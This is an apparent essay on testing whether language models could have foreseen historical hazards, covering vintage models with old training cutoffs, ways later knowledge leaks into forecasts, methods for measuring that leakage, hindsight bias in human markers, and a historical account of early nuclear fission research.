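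Another experiment tested whether vintage models can do something entirely absent from their training text. Levine and colleagues showed them a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. The models solved few problems, and every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. For the best solution, talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size.

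The team planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The model comparable to GPT-3 does not seem to have been released yet. *Time Machine Experiments*, a paper from September 2026, still describes talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

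### Teaching a vintage model to answer questions

After training on old books, a model can only continue a text, so it may follow a question with three more questions, as an examination paper would. Developers usually correct this with further training on example conversations, but modern people or models write those examples, which can therefore teach the model modern knowledge.

Levine and colleagues worked around this in three stages. They first made questions and answers out of old reference works with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's responses to a wide range of requests, and they trained talkie towards the responses that Claude judged better. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations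 between it and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The team acknowledges that modern judges inevitably shape the model. An earlier, smaller version of talkie came out of the second stage answering in listicles, a format it almost certainly didn't learn from books of the 1920s. This style doesn't matter in a hazard test, but the judge's modern knowledge might. A judge trained on accounts of what radium did to the people who handled it could rate cautious answers about radium more highly, and talkie would then learn caution that was absent from the old literature. The team hopes eventually to use vintage models as judges.

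Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Each example answer could use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this", and a program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Modern models still helped choose the examples, and one wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked.

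This strictness probably makes TypewriterLM's answers worse. A modern judge preferred them to GPT-1900's only 46.5% of the time, though GPT-1900 is less than half TypewriterLM's size. GPT-1900 had learned to converse from answers that a modern model wrote freely.

GPT-1900 is also the model from Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla's pre-1900 project on the photoelectric effect. The project's results are hard to interpret either way. The failures prove little, because a model this weak would probably have failed whatever the literature of 1900 contained. Luo and colleagues tested the model before conversational training on difficult grade-school science questions, most with four options, and measured its accuracy at 23.9%, about what guessing would achieve.

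The one output that came close to light quanta is also hard to interpret. The modern model that wrote GPT-1900's example answers had certainly read about light quanta, so the idea could have come from that model. Someone who already knows the answer can also usually find a promising sentence among many outputs. A fair test would fix the number of attempts beforehand and have the judge grade them all.

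This training also leaves a gap for hazard forecasts, because old books seldom state probabilities. Testers could get a probability by comparing how likely the model rates "yes" and "no" as the next word. They could also give it practice on questions that were settled before its cutoff. For example, a model whose training data ends in 1913 could make forecasts as of 1880 about the years up to 1900, and its trainers could correct them without giving it any information from after 1913.

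### Which dates are available

Finance researchers have built families of models with different cutoffs, because backtesting a trading rule requires forecasts at many dates, each from a model that stops just before the forecast. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, separately trained twelve models on about 100 billion tokens each, with a cutoff in every year from 2013 to 2024. ChronoGPT has a version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024, according to *Reading or Remembering?* (2026). To teach these models to follow instructions, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to classify example conversations by whether they reflected knowledge from before or after 2000, and warns that GPT-4.1 may have misclassified some.

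The historical models have fewer cutoff dates. Ranke-4B, which Göttlich and colleagues built at the University of Zurich for historical research, comes closest to a family of models, with five versions trained on 80 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoffs | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | Research on history and language |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939, 1946 | Research on history |
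| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | Research on language models |
| ChronoGPT | 1.55 billion | Each year, 1999–2024 | Finance |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | Each year, 2013–2024 | Finance |

Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs in 1933 and 1939, two of the most useful years for testing forecasts of fission. But the year alone isn't precise enough for the 1939 version, because scientists announced fission that January. A model whose training data stops at the start of the year would have to predict the discovery, while one whose data stops at the end would have been trained on months of writing about it. Testers would need to know exactly which texts from 1939 were in the training data. Models with monthly cutoffs would solve this problem, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes a set of them, but they cover only 2013 to 2024.

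For recombinant DNA and CFCs, the useful cutoffs are around 1973 and 1974, and no published model seems to have either. The nearest earlier models are the StoriesLM family, which have cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, according to Luo and colleagues. These models have only 110 million parameters, were trained on American newspapers, and are designed to fill in missing words rather than write answers. The nearest later cutoff is 1999, for ChronoGPT, and by then the outcomes of both cases were in textbooks.

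Testers could in principle give a model with an earlier cutoff the later papers during the test. But Ranke-4B's latest version has a 1946 cutoff, seven years before Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA. It would have to learn molecular biology from whatever the testers could fit into a prompt.

Copyright is one reason for the gap. In the United States, works published in that period are generally protected for 95 years, so those from 1939 will enter the public domain in 2035 and those from 1973 in 2069. The main exceptions are works from before 1964 whose owners failed to renew their rights. The years from 1964 until the spread of the web in the 1990s are the hardest to cover, because most of their text is still under copyright and predates online publishing.

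Copyright doesn't rule out a model with a cutoff of 1973, since most of the web pages used to train modern models are also under copyright. But the scientific journals of the 1970s are harder to collect than web pages because they exist mainly as scans that publishers control. Anyone running the recombinant DNA and CFC tests with a clean model would have to train it themselves and would probably need the publishers' cooperation.

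### Clean and weak, or strong and contaminated

Even the clean models that exist are far weaker than the systems a funder or regulator would consult. On the science questions on which GPT-1900 did no better than guessing, Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of talkie's parameters, scored 51.6%, and today's leading models are far more capable still.

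Vintage models are also surprisingly poor at recalling events from before their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues asked them about well-known events from that period and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some accurate detail. talkie answered correctly for 34.5% of the events and TypewriterLM for 6.2%. A model that can't recall famous events is unlikely to connect two obscure findings from different journals, which foreseeing a hazard often requires.

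Modern models do better even on tasks about the past. *Chronologic* found that recent reasoning models scored above 90% on questions about historical knowledge and on filling gaps in old texts, whereas talkie struggled to fill the gaps. However, talkie beat GPT-4o at writing passages that could have appeared in a given historical setting.

Some of TypewriterLM's measured weakness comes from tests written in modern English. Luo and colleagues rewrote a standard test, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, in 1800s prose. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of GPT-2 XL, a modern model from 2019, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. A hazard test should therefore word its questions in the language of the period, or it will partly measure how well the model handles modern English.

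*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* reports that more text and larger models narrow the gap for models with recent cutoffs. Its models had up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of dated web text. Historical models have less room to grow because the amount of text written before 1931 is fixed. If the trillion tokens that Levine and colleagues hope to collect produce a model like the original ChatGPT, it will be about as capable as what the public could use in late 2022.

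The two kinds of model therefore support different conclusions. If talkie or one of its successors foresaw a real hazard, and a check of its training text found no leak, that would be impressive, because it would show that even a weak model could find the warning in the literature of the time. If it foresaw nothing, the most likely explanation would be that the model is weak. A correct forecast from a modern model means little, because the model may remember the outcome. A failure would be troubling, because a model that was trained on the history of a disaster and still can't explain how the research could lead to it should not be advising anyone on new research.

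A regulator could not learn from either result how well a leading model of 2026 forecasts hazards. The most promising way to get closer to an answer is probably to train vintage models of several sizes on the same text and see whether their hazard forecasts improve with size. Levine and colleagues intend to do this for forecasting in general. A steady improvement would be some reason to expect better forecasts from larger models, but the leading ones are so much larger that any estimate for them would be a long extrapolation.

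### What the training text leaves out

Even a perfectly clean model of unlimited size could learn only from what people wrote down, archives kept and someone has since digitised. Göttlich and colleagues report that Ahmad, a speaker at their workshop, warned that each of these steps favours some countries and languages over others. In TypewriterLM, for example, nearly 98% of the training text comes from books in Harvard's library and 0.13% from the scientific papers of the Royal Society. The text therefore contains far more about the world of 1913 in general than about its science.

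Much of the physics of the 1930s was published in German, including the report that led to the recognition of fission, so a forecaster that reads only English could miss a danger that physicists in Berlin would have seen. talkie's text is almost all English because its makers are native English speakers and wanted to check their sources closely, though they say other languages are a high priority. Vintage models in other languages exist but are small. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models with at most a few hundred million parameters, trained on 3.1 billion words from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents one in Classical Chinese.

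Much of what scientists know is never published. Laboratories rarely report failed experiments, and a paper's description of a method leaves out most of the skill needed to make it work. A forecaster that relies on published text can therefore miss some hazards and overstate others. A technician whose hands had begun to redden in February 1896 would have known something that no journal had yet printed. A forecaster with only a published account of a dangerous procedure may greatly underestimate how hard it is to carry out.

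Secrecy is harder to allow for because it tends to begin when a field starts to look dangerous. Researchers may then publish less just when a warning would be most valuable, so a model's training data would include fewer papers from the field even though insiders knew that activity was increasing.

Letters and secret reports that came out later create the opposite problem. A letter that a physicist wrote in 1939 and a historian published in 1970 is correctly dated 1939, but the public could not have read it then. If the test is meant to show what a careful reader of the open literature could have foreseen, testers should sort documents by when they became public and leave the letter out. For a test of what a government with access to secret work could have foreseen, they should include the letter only if the government could have seen it at the time. Testers have to choose between these before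 they train the model, because they can't take the letter out afterwards.

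## How knowledge of the outcome gets in, and how to measure it

Researchers use "temporal leakage" for any leak of later information to a forecaster, and "logical leakage" for a leak through the question itself. Knowing what happened may also lead testers to mark answers more generously than they realise.

### Leaks in training

Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text to remove anything written after 1930, but some later material got through. An earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws, although he did not take office until 1933. The released version also retains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

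This matters for a question about atomic weapons. Text about the postwar order was almost certainly written in 1945 or later, when many accounts of the war ended with Hiroshima. The first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy. If talkie was given the physics of 1930 and predicted a weapon, testers could not tell whether the prediction came from the physics or from stray postwar documents. Its informal remark that a second world war was unlikely doesn't show that it was free of later information, since a model can contain a fact without using it in a particular answer.

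According to Levine and colleagues, such text can come from misdated modern documents or from later introductions and footnotes in reprints. For example, a library might list a 1950 reprint of a 1904 lecture on radium under 1904, even though the reprint has a new preface about the illnesses of people who had worked with radium. The team's filter checked for short sequences of words that don't belong before 1931, but it assessed each document as a whole, so a long old book with one modern footnote could easily pass.

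Text-recognition software sometimes inserts modern facts into old texts. These are harder to spot, because the page itself has the right date. If the software filled in a smudged sentence about an unknown particle with something physicists learned later, only a comparison with the original scan would reveal the mistake.

A vintage model trained with a modern judge may pick up hindsight from it, which searching the historical collection would not reveal. To check for this, testers could ask the model the hazard questions before and after that training and see whether its probabilities changed.

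Developers' stated cutoff dates are not reliable either. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because in October newspapers had discussed a possible visit. A few months' uncertainty hardly matters when a model of the 2020s is tested on a disaster of the 1940s, but it would matter for Ranke-4B's 1939 version.

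### Leaks through search engines and archives

Testers often let a forecaster use a search engine set to return only pages from before the test date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such date filters on 393 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, setting the cutoff to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after that day, and for 41% it returned a page that revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's rates were 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages, and its grades exactly matched human grades about three-quarters of the time.

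The leaks greatly improved the forecasts. On 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, a language model given only pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. When given the pages that leaked the most, it scored 0.108.

El Lahib and colleagues found four causes:

- **Updated pages.** A database of missile tests first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023.
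- **Surrounding material.** An article from 2016 was clean, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page supposedly last updated in 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

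The last cause would be hard to remove from a hazard test. If a modern encyclopedia article on an old dye mentions no injuries, that is good evidence that the dye was harmless, even if the article contains no dates after 1900.

Leakage was also more common for older test dates. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, probably because site owners had had more time to update the pages for the older questions. The problem is probably worse for science from the 1930s, because site owners could have updated pages about it at any time since the web began.

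Search rankings can reveal later events even when the pages themselves contain no later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and found the Wuhan Institute of Virology near the top, although it became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Search engines rank old pages with current software, which reflects what later became important. In a hazard test, a search for "uranium" in the literature of 1938 could rank the few papers that led to the bomb above hundreds about pigments and ores.

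Testers can throw out pages that mention later events, but this can also remove misleading evidence from the time. Suppose an old reference page said that radium was good for the health, and its owner later corrected it. A filter would remove the corrected page, so the test would lack the false reassurance that a forecaster of the time would have had to overcome. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a fixed collection of dated documents with a simple program that only counts words. This finds less, but it doesn't use information about which papers became famous.

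A fixed collection is still biased because, as Evans conceded, people keep more text on subjects they later care about. Collecting by journal instead of by subject would help. A complete run of a physics journal for 1938 contains whatever its editors accepted that year, before they knew which subjects would matter later.

### Questions that give themselves away

Paleka and colleagues give a more realistic example than their time traveller's question about alien life. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If that question appears in a backtest run in 2025, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

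In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions were about events that had resolved early, so anyone who knew they had resolved could answer without forecasting. In another, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

A third dataset had a different flaw. A language model had written its questions from news reports, and some of them gave away the answer. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Nobody would have asked this in advance, so the answer is almost certainly "yes". Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from the dataset and gave it no news. It was right on more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, and on up to 80% of those with four options, where guessing gives 25%.

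A hazard question that names the injury, such as the one about X-rays burning the skin, has the same flaw. Testers could add similar questions about injuries that did not happen, but Paleka and colleagues found that this only partly fixes the problem, because the questions remain oddly specific. It is safer to use the same general wording and the same time limit for every line of research, including the harmless ones.

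### Comparing errors before and after the cutoff

Testers can't find every leak, so they also need to estimate how much the leaks improved the score. They usually compare a model's errors on events before its knowledge cutoff with its errors on later events. If the model does much better on the earlier events, it probably memorized their outcomes.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can't be trusted. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have remembered the answers. Four of the five still scored significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score. A model has fresher background knowledge about the months just after its cutoff than about the following year, and this produces the same pattern of scores as leakage. Zhang and Stadie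 prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate the two, however many questions there are.

They propose two ways to get the missing information. The first uses only questions settled close to the model's training cutoff. Background knowledge should become outdated gradually, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in forecast error there suggests leakage. This method measures leakage near the cutoff but not over the whole test.

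The second uses another model as a control. The control must not have seen any of the outcomes, and its background knowledge must go stale at about the same rate. Suppose the scores are as follows (the numbers are invented, and lower is better):

| | Events before the tested model's cutoff | Events after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Clean control | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

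The control's error rose by 0.03 with no help from memory, so the tested model's error would have risen by about that much anyway. The rest of its rise is the inflation, $B$, the amount by which leakage flattered the score on the earlier events:

$$B = 0.08 - 0.03 = 0.05$$

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{measured score} + B = 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17$$

Another model that scored 0.15 without leakage would have ranked below this one before the adjustment and above it afterward. The simple check would have counted the whole 0.08 as leakage and adjusted this model's score to 0.20.

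Partial memories do surprising damage. Suppose an honest forecaster would have given a disaster a probability of 0.2, and the disaster happened. The squared error is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway towards the truth, to 0.6, the error falls to $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Half a memory has removed three-quarters of the error. In general, if $b_0$ is the honest squared error and memory moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth, the inflation is

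$$b_0 \times w(2-w)$$

Inflation is therefore greatest for outcomes that were surprising at the time and that people wrote about a great deal afterwards. Most of the disasters anyone would want in a hazard test fit this description.

Zhang and Stadie checked their methods by deliberately leaking outcomes into training data. They trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's version. A single document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. The number of documents needed for a given improvement would probably differ for a model trained from scratch on a much larger collection, but the experiment shows that a few stray documents can improve a model's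 score.

They then tested leading models and found a jump of 0.078 in one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its stated cutoff of December 2025. Comparison with a matched control showed no significant leakage in five other models that the simple check would have flagged, although the comparison could have missed small leaks.

### Asking what the model remembers

Another approach is to test the memory directly. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave a language model the name of a company and a date, and asked whether its share price rose or fell that day. They supplied no news and told the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recall. They call their measure lookahead propensity:

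$$\text{lookahead propensity} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

$P(\text{up})$ and $P(\text{down})$ are the probabilities the model assigns to those two answers. A value near 1 means the model gives one of these answers, and a value near 0 means it outputs "unknown".

In July 2020 Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares at one point traded about 318% higher the next day. Given only the company and the date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". In 7,806 queries about dates in 2024, after the model's training cutoff, its lookahead propensity never exceeded 0.0001.

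A model can memorize an outcome without using it in a forecast, so Gao and colleagues also tested whether memorization affected forecasts. They had the model rate 91,357 news headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. Its ratings predicted the next day's returns better where its lookahead propensity was higher, but this pattern disappeared for headlines from after the cutoff. They would expect both results if the model was using memorized outcomes.

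For hazards, testers could ask a model whether research on a named substance had led to serious harm by a certain year, with "unknown" as an option. Asking about fission would add nothing, because every modern model would answer "yes." The question would be more useful for choosing cases. An obscure industrial chemical for which a model answers "unknown" makes a fairer test than a famous one, though the model may still have a partial memory of the outcome.

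The same idea could work on vintage models. Testers could compare the probability talkie assigns to the sentence "A single bomb destroyed the city of Hiroshima" with the probability it assigns when Hiroshima is replaced by another Japanese city of similar size. If talkie's training data really ended in 1930, nothing in it would make Hiroshima the more likely city.

### Telling a model to ignore what came later

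Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured how well an instruction keeps such memories out of a forecast. They gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. About 200 of the questions were settled before every model's cutoff, and the rest after all the cutoffs. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two.

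Human forecasters did almost equally well on both sets of questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions were not much harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose training did not, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model's training covered, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

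Some of the remaining gap may come from background knowledge rather than remembered outcomes, as Zhang and Stadie's work suggests. This makes little difference for a hazard test, because a forecaster that is supposed to predict from 1939 should have neither kind of knowledge from later years.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and world affairs, perhaps because people write so much more about elections and wars than about quarterly sales. People have also written a great deal about the atomic bomb, so the instruction may work less well on questions about it too.

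Models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps than the others (0.086 against 0.064), although such models had done best in the earlier experiment with questions like the one about the Tokyo Olympics. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. The Olympics questions tested whether a model could give the answer that suited the date, which reasoning helps with. Li and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities were still suspiciously accurate.

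Nearly 99% of the reasoning models' written explanations contained nothing from after the cutoff, but the forecasts were still too accurate. For example, one model gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, on the grounds that such ceasefires are rare. On a similar question whose outcome could not have been in its training data, the same kind of reasoning led to a forecast of 45%.

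Machine unlearning methods, which change the model itself, might do better. But Asai and colleagues note that most of them require access to the model's parameters or further training, which outside testers of a commercial model usually don't have.

### Dating the model's reasons

Reading a model's explanation can still catch the leaks that appear openly in it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, an earlier paper from Zhang and Stadie's group, describes a systematic method that splits the explanation into single claims, finds when each became public, and estimates how much each affected the forecast. The researchers estimate a claim's effect by running the model with different subsets of the claims and averaging how much the result changes when they add that claim. The leakage rate is the share of the total effect that comes from claims that were not yet public.

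Suppose a forecaster predicts, as of January 1896, that X-rays will injure people and gives three reasons. The rays pass through flesh (effect on the forecast 0.20), strong electric light burns skin (0.15), and the rays cause mutations (0.15). Nobody showed that X-rays cause mutations until 1927, so the leakage rate is that reason's share of the total effect, $0.15 / 0.50$, or 30%.

The paper tested three models, which still had leakage rates of 5.2%, 2.7% and 1.0% when instructed to respect the cutoff. Adding a date-filtered search engine raised the rates to 13.1%, 8.9% and 4.7%. On questions settled after every model's training cutoff, which the models could not have answered from memory, search alone led to rates of 17% to 18.5%. The researchers also built a system that discards claims from after the forecast cutoff and makes a new forecast from the rest. It kept the rates on the original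 questions below 2%, with only a small loss of accuracy compared with unchecked search.

These percentages cover only the reasons that a model gives. Li and colleagues found leakage behind explanations that looked clean, so a low rate doesn't show that a forecast is free of it. For hazards, the method is probably most useful for tracing leaks, because it would show testers which later fact had got in, and they could then look for the document it came from.

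### Comparing an older model with a newer one

The most direct measurement needs two versions of the same model, one of them trained only on text from before the events. Yan and colleagues used DatedGPT, which has a version for every year. They had two versions rate each of 61,290 news headlines about companies as good, bad or neutral. One was the version whose training data ended before the year of the headline, and the other was the 2024 version. They then tested whether the difference between the two ratings helped to predict the next day's return.

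A difference of one standard deviation went with a return about 0.26 percentage points higher, which the paper calls the lookahead premium. A relationship this strong would almost never arise by chance ($t = 10.65$). The ratings made without hindsight also predicted returns, with an effect of about 0.28 points in a separate analysis, so hindsight had roughly as much predictive value as everything the model could legitimately work out from the headline.

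Ranke-4B would allow a similar comparison for fission. Testers could give its 1933 and 1946 versions the same physics papers from the early 1930s and ask both what the research might lead to. If only the 1946 version predicted a weapon, hindsight would be the obvious explanation. The 1933 version's answer would deserve attention if it predicted one too.

### Why a few hazards are too few

Most of these measurements need many questions. Even with 1,646, Zhang and Stadie could reliably detect a leak in their comparisons of leading models only if it changed the Brier score by at least 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model.

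A rough calculation shows how much worse this gets with a handful of cases. Suppose that the effect of leakage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3. The smallest average effect that testers could reliably detect with $n$ questions is then about

$$2.8 \times \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where 2.8 is the multiplier that Zhang and Stadie use. Detecting an inflation of 0.05 would take about 280 questions. With ten hazards, the smallest detectable inflation would be about 0.27, which is more than the entire score of a forecaster that always answers 50%.

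The methods also fit historical hazards badly in ways that adding cases would not fix. A modern model's cutoff falls decades after fission, CFCs and recombinant DNA, so there are no cases near the cutoff in which to look for a jump. The available clean controls are vintage models, which are weak, and Zhang and Stadie show that using too weak a control exaggerates leakage. When they replaced a matched control with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, the leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055, although the matched control had shown no significant leakage.

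Testers could instead measure leakage on a few thousand ordinary questions from the same decades, about elections, prices and minor discoveries, and use the result to estimate leakage on the hazard questions. This would at least identify a badly contaminated model. But an average over ordinary questions would probably understate the leakage on Hiroshima, because knowing the outcome inflates forecasts most when the outcome was surprising and later became famous.

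### Hindsight in the testers

Like language models, people have difficulty setting aside what they know. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome had really happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

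Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, and those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory the figures were 21% and 38%, so the effect did not depend on the outcome being true. The groups also disagreed about which facts in the account were important. In a follow-up experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and they still gave that outcome too high a probability.

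Hindsight bias can affect a hazard test both when it is designed and when the forecasts are marked. Someone who knows about Hiroshima will find the warning signs in the physics of the 1930s more obvious than they were, and may set the test date too early or include too many of the papers that turned out to matter. When marking, the same person may read "this work could release dangerous energies" as a forecast of the bomb, while someone who had never heard of the bomb might think it vague enough to describe a laboratory fire.

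Comparisons with human forecasters need the same care. Li and colleagues counted only the human forecasts from the first two weeks of each question, before much news about the outcome could have arrived. A hazard test could similarly use what scientists wrote at the time rather than what they later remembered thinking.

The usual remedy is blind marking, in which the markers do not know whose answer they are reading or, if possible, which answer should be right. For a hazard test it could work like this:

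1. The testers write down what counts as a correct mechanism before they see any forecasts.
2. Someone else removes names, dates and turns of phrase that would identify the forecaster, and mixes the model's answers with warnings that scientists of the period published.
3. Each marker gets a forecast and four short accounts of harm, one from the case in question and three from other cases, and picks the one that the forecast fits best.
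4. The testers compare the markers' choices with the 25% that guessing would produce.

The third step uses Fischhoff's finding as a safeguard. Markers will often choose the wrong account if a forecast is vague, because it fits several about equally well, but most will choose the right one if the forecast describes the mechanism.

Blinding works poorly for the most famous cases. Any marker who can follow an argument about splitting uranium already knows the outcome, and removing the word "uranium" would not hide it for long. Fischhoff also found, in work with Paul Slovic in 1977, that people showed less hindsight bias when they had to explain how the opposite result could have come about, though the bias did not disappear. Before marking an answer on fission, a marker could therefore write a paragraph on why a well-informed physicist of the time might have expected nothing to come of it.

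## Nuclear fission: what could be foreseen between 1930 and 1940

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, into two large pieces. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first convincing evidence of it in Berlin in December 1938, and fission bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Fission is a useful case for a backtest because nobody disputes the outcome and historians can date much of the evidence to the day.

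Testers could ask the same question at every test date, changing only the subject: "Within fifteen years, could research on this subject give anyone the means to kill tens of thousands of people at once? How likely is that, and how would it happen?" The question is about danger rather than realised harm, and it doesn't mention bombs or uranium. Testers could also ask it about cosmic rays and low-temperature physics, which physicists were studying in the same years, as negative controls.

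### Why neutrons mattered

Physicists knew early in the twentieth century that atoms held enormous energy. Burning one carbon atom releases a few electron volts (a unit of energy used for single atoms). As the physicist Leo Szilard explained in *Creative Intelligence and Society* (1946), a radium atom releases several million when it emits an alpha particle (a fast helium nucleus).

The difficulty was getting the energy out of the nucleus. Radium releases it over many centuries, and nobody could speed this up. Physicists learned to break up other nuclei by firing alpha particles or protons at them, but these particles are electrically charged, so they lose energy to the atoms they pass, and nearly all of them stop before they hit a nucleus. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery, reports that when protons were fired at lithium,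 about one in a hundred million split a nucleus, and each split released some 17 million electron volts. If every proton started with one million electron volts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

The neutron, which James Chadwick identified in 1932, has no charge, so it can travel through matter until it meets a nucleus. But physicists had to make neutrons with the same inefficient charged particles. They needed a reaction that a neutron could start and that would release new neutrons to continue it, which is a chain reaction. Whether it keeps going depends on a simple product:

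$$k = \nu \times p$$

Here $\nu$ is the average number of neutrons each reaction releases, and $p$ is the chance that each one causes another reaction. The chain dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if $k$ is above 1. With $k = 2$, a single neutron leads to about a million neutrons after twenty steps.

Fission turned out to be such a reaction. It releases about 200 million electron volts per nucleus. Heavy nuclei also contain a larger share of neutrons than medium-sized ones, so the pieces have neutrons to spare. The number released per fission determined what share of them had to cause another fission for the chain to grow. With 2 neutrons, more than half had to do so, while with 3.5, 29% was enough.

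### The end of 1930

At this date the question would be about the structure of the atom. A forecaster would find that people had been predicting atomic explosives for almost thirty years. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might lack only a detonator. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that humanity would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to travel to the Moon before that happened.

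The physicist Robert Millikan was among the sceptics. He argued in 1928 that only the heavy radioactive elements would release energy by breaking up, and that they made up less than 1% of all matter, so people could never do great damage this way. His physics was partly right, but as Badash and colleagues point out, 1% of the minable crust is still a very large amount.

None of the people who predicted atomic weapons knew how to release the energy. A forecaster that answered "atomic bombs" would be repeating Wells, and should get little credit for the mechanism. A reasonable probability for atomic weapons within fifteen years was perhaps 1 or 2%, since physicists had tried and failed for decades to change the rate of radioactive decay. If the limit had been ten years, the correct answer would have been no.

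People's private opinions could differ from what they published. In about 1930 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that experiments on the nucleus might someday matter for the country's defence, but in public he usually dismissed such ideas. A test limited to the open literature should leave this conversation out.

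### Late 1933

By late 1933, a forecast could be about the neutron. In September Rutherford told the British Association that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was talking moonshine. The *New York Herald Tribune* ran the headline "Atom-Powered World Absurd", although Rutherford had ruled out atomic power only with existing methods and knowledge. Several American scientists agreed with him. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators at Berkeley, thought it was a matter of marksmanship, meaning how accurately particles could be made to hit nuclei.

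The newspaper reports annoyed Szilard, who had recently fled to London from Berlin. He was crossing a street that September or October (his accounts differ) when he thought of the chain reaction. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls realising that an element which released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, if there was enough of it in one place. He did not know of any such element.

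Szilard's best candidate was beryllium. According to the published masses of the elements, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to fall apart and release a neutron, and he thought a passing neutron might trigger this. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable.

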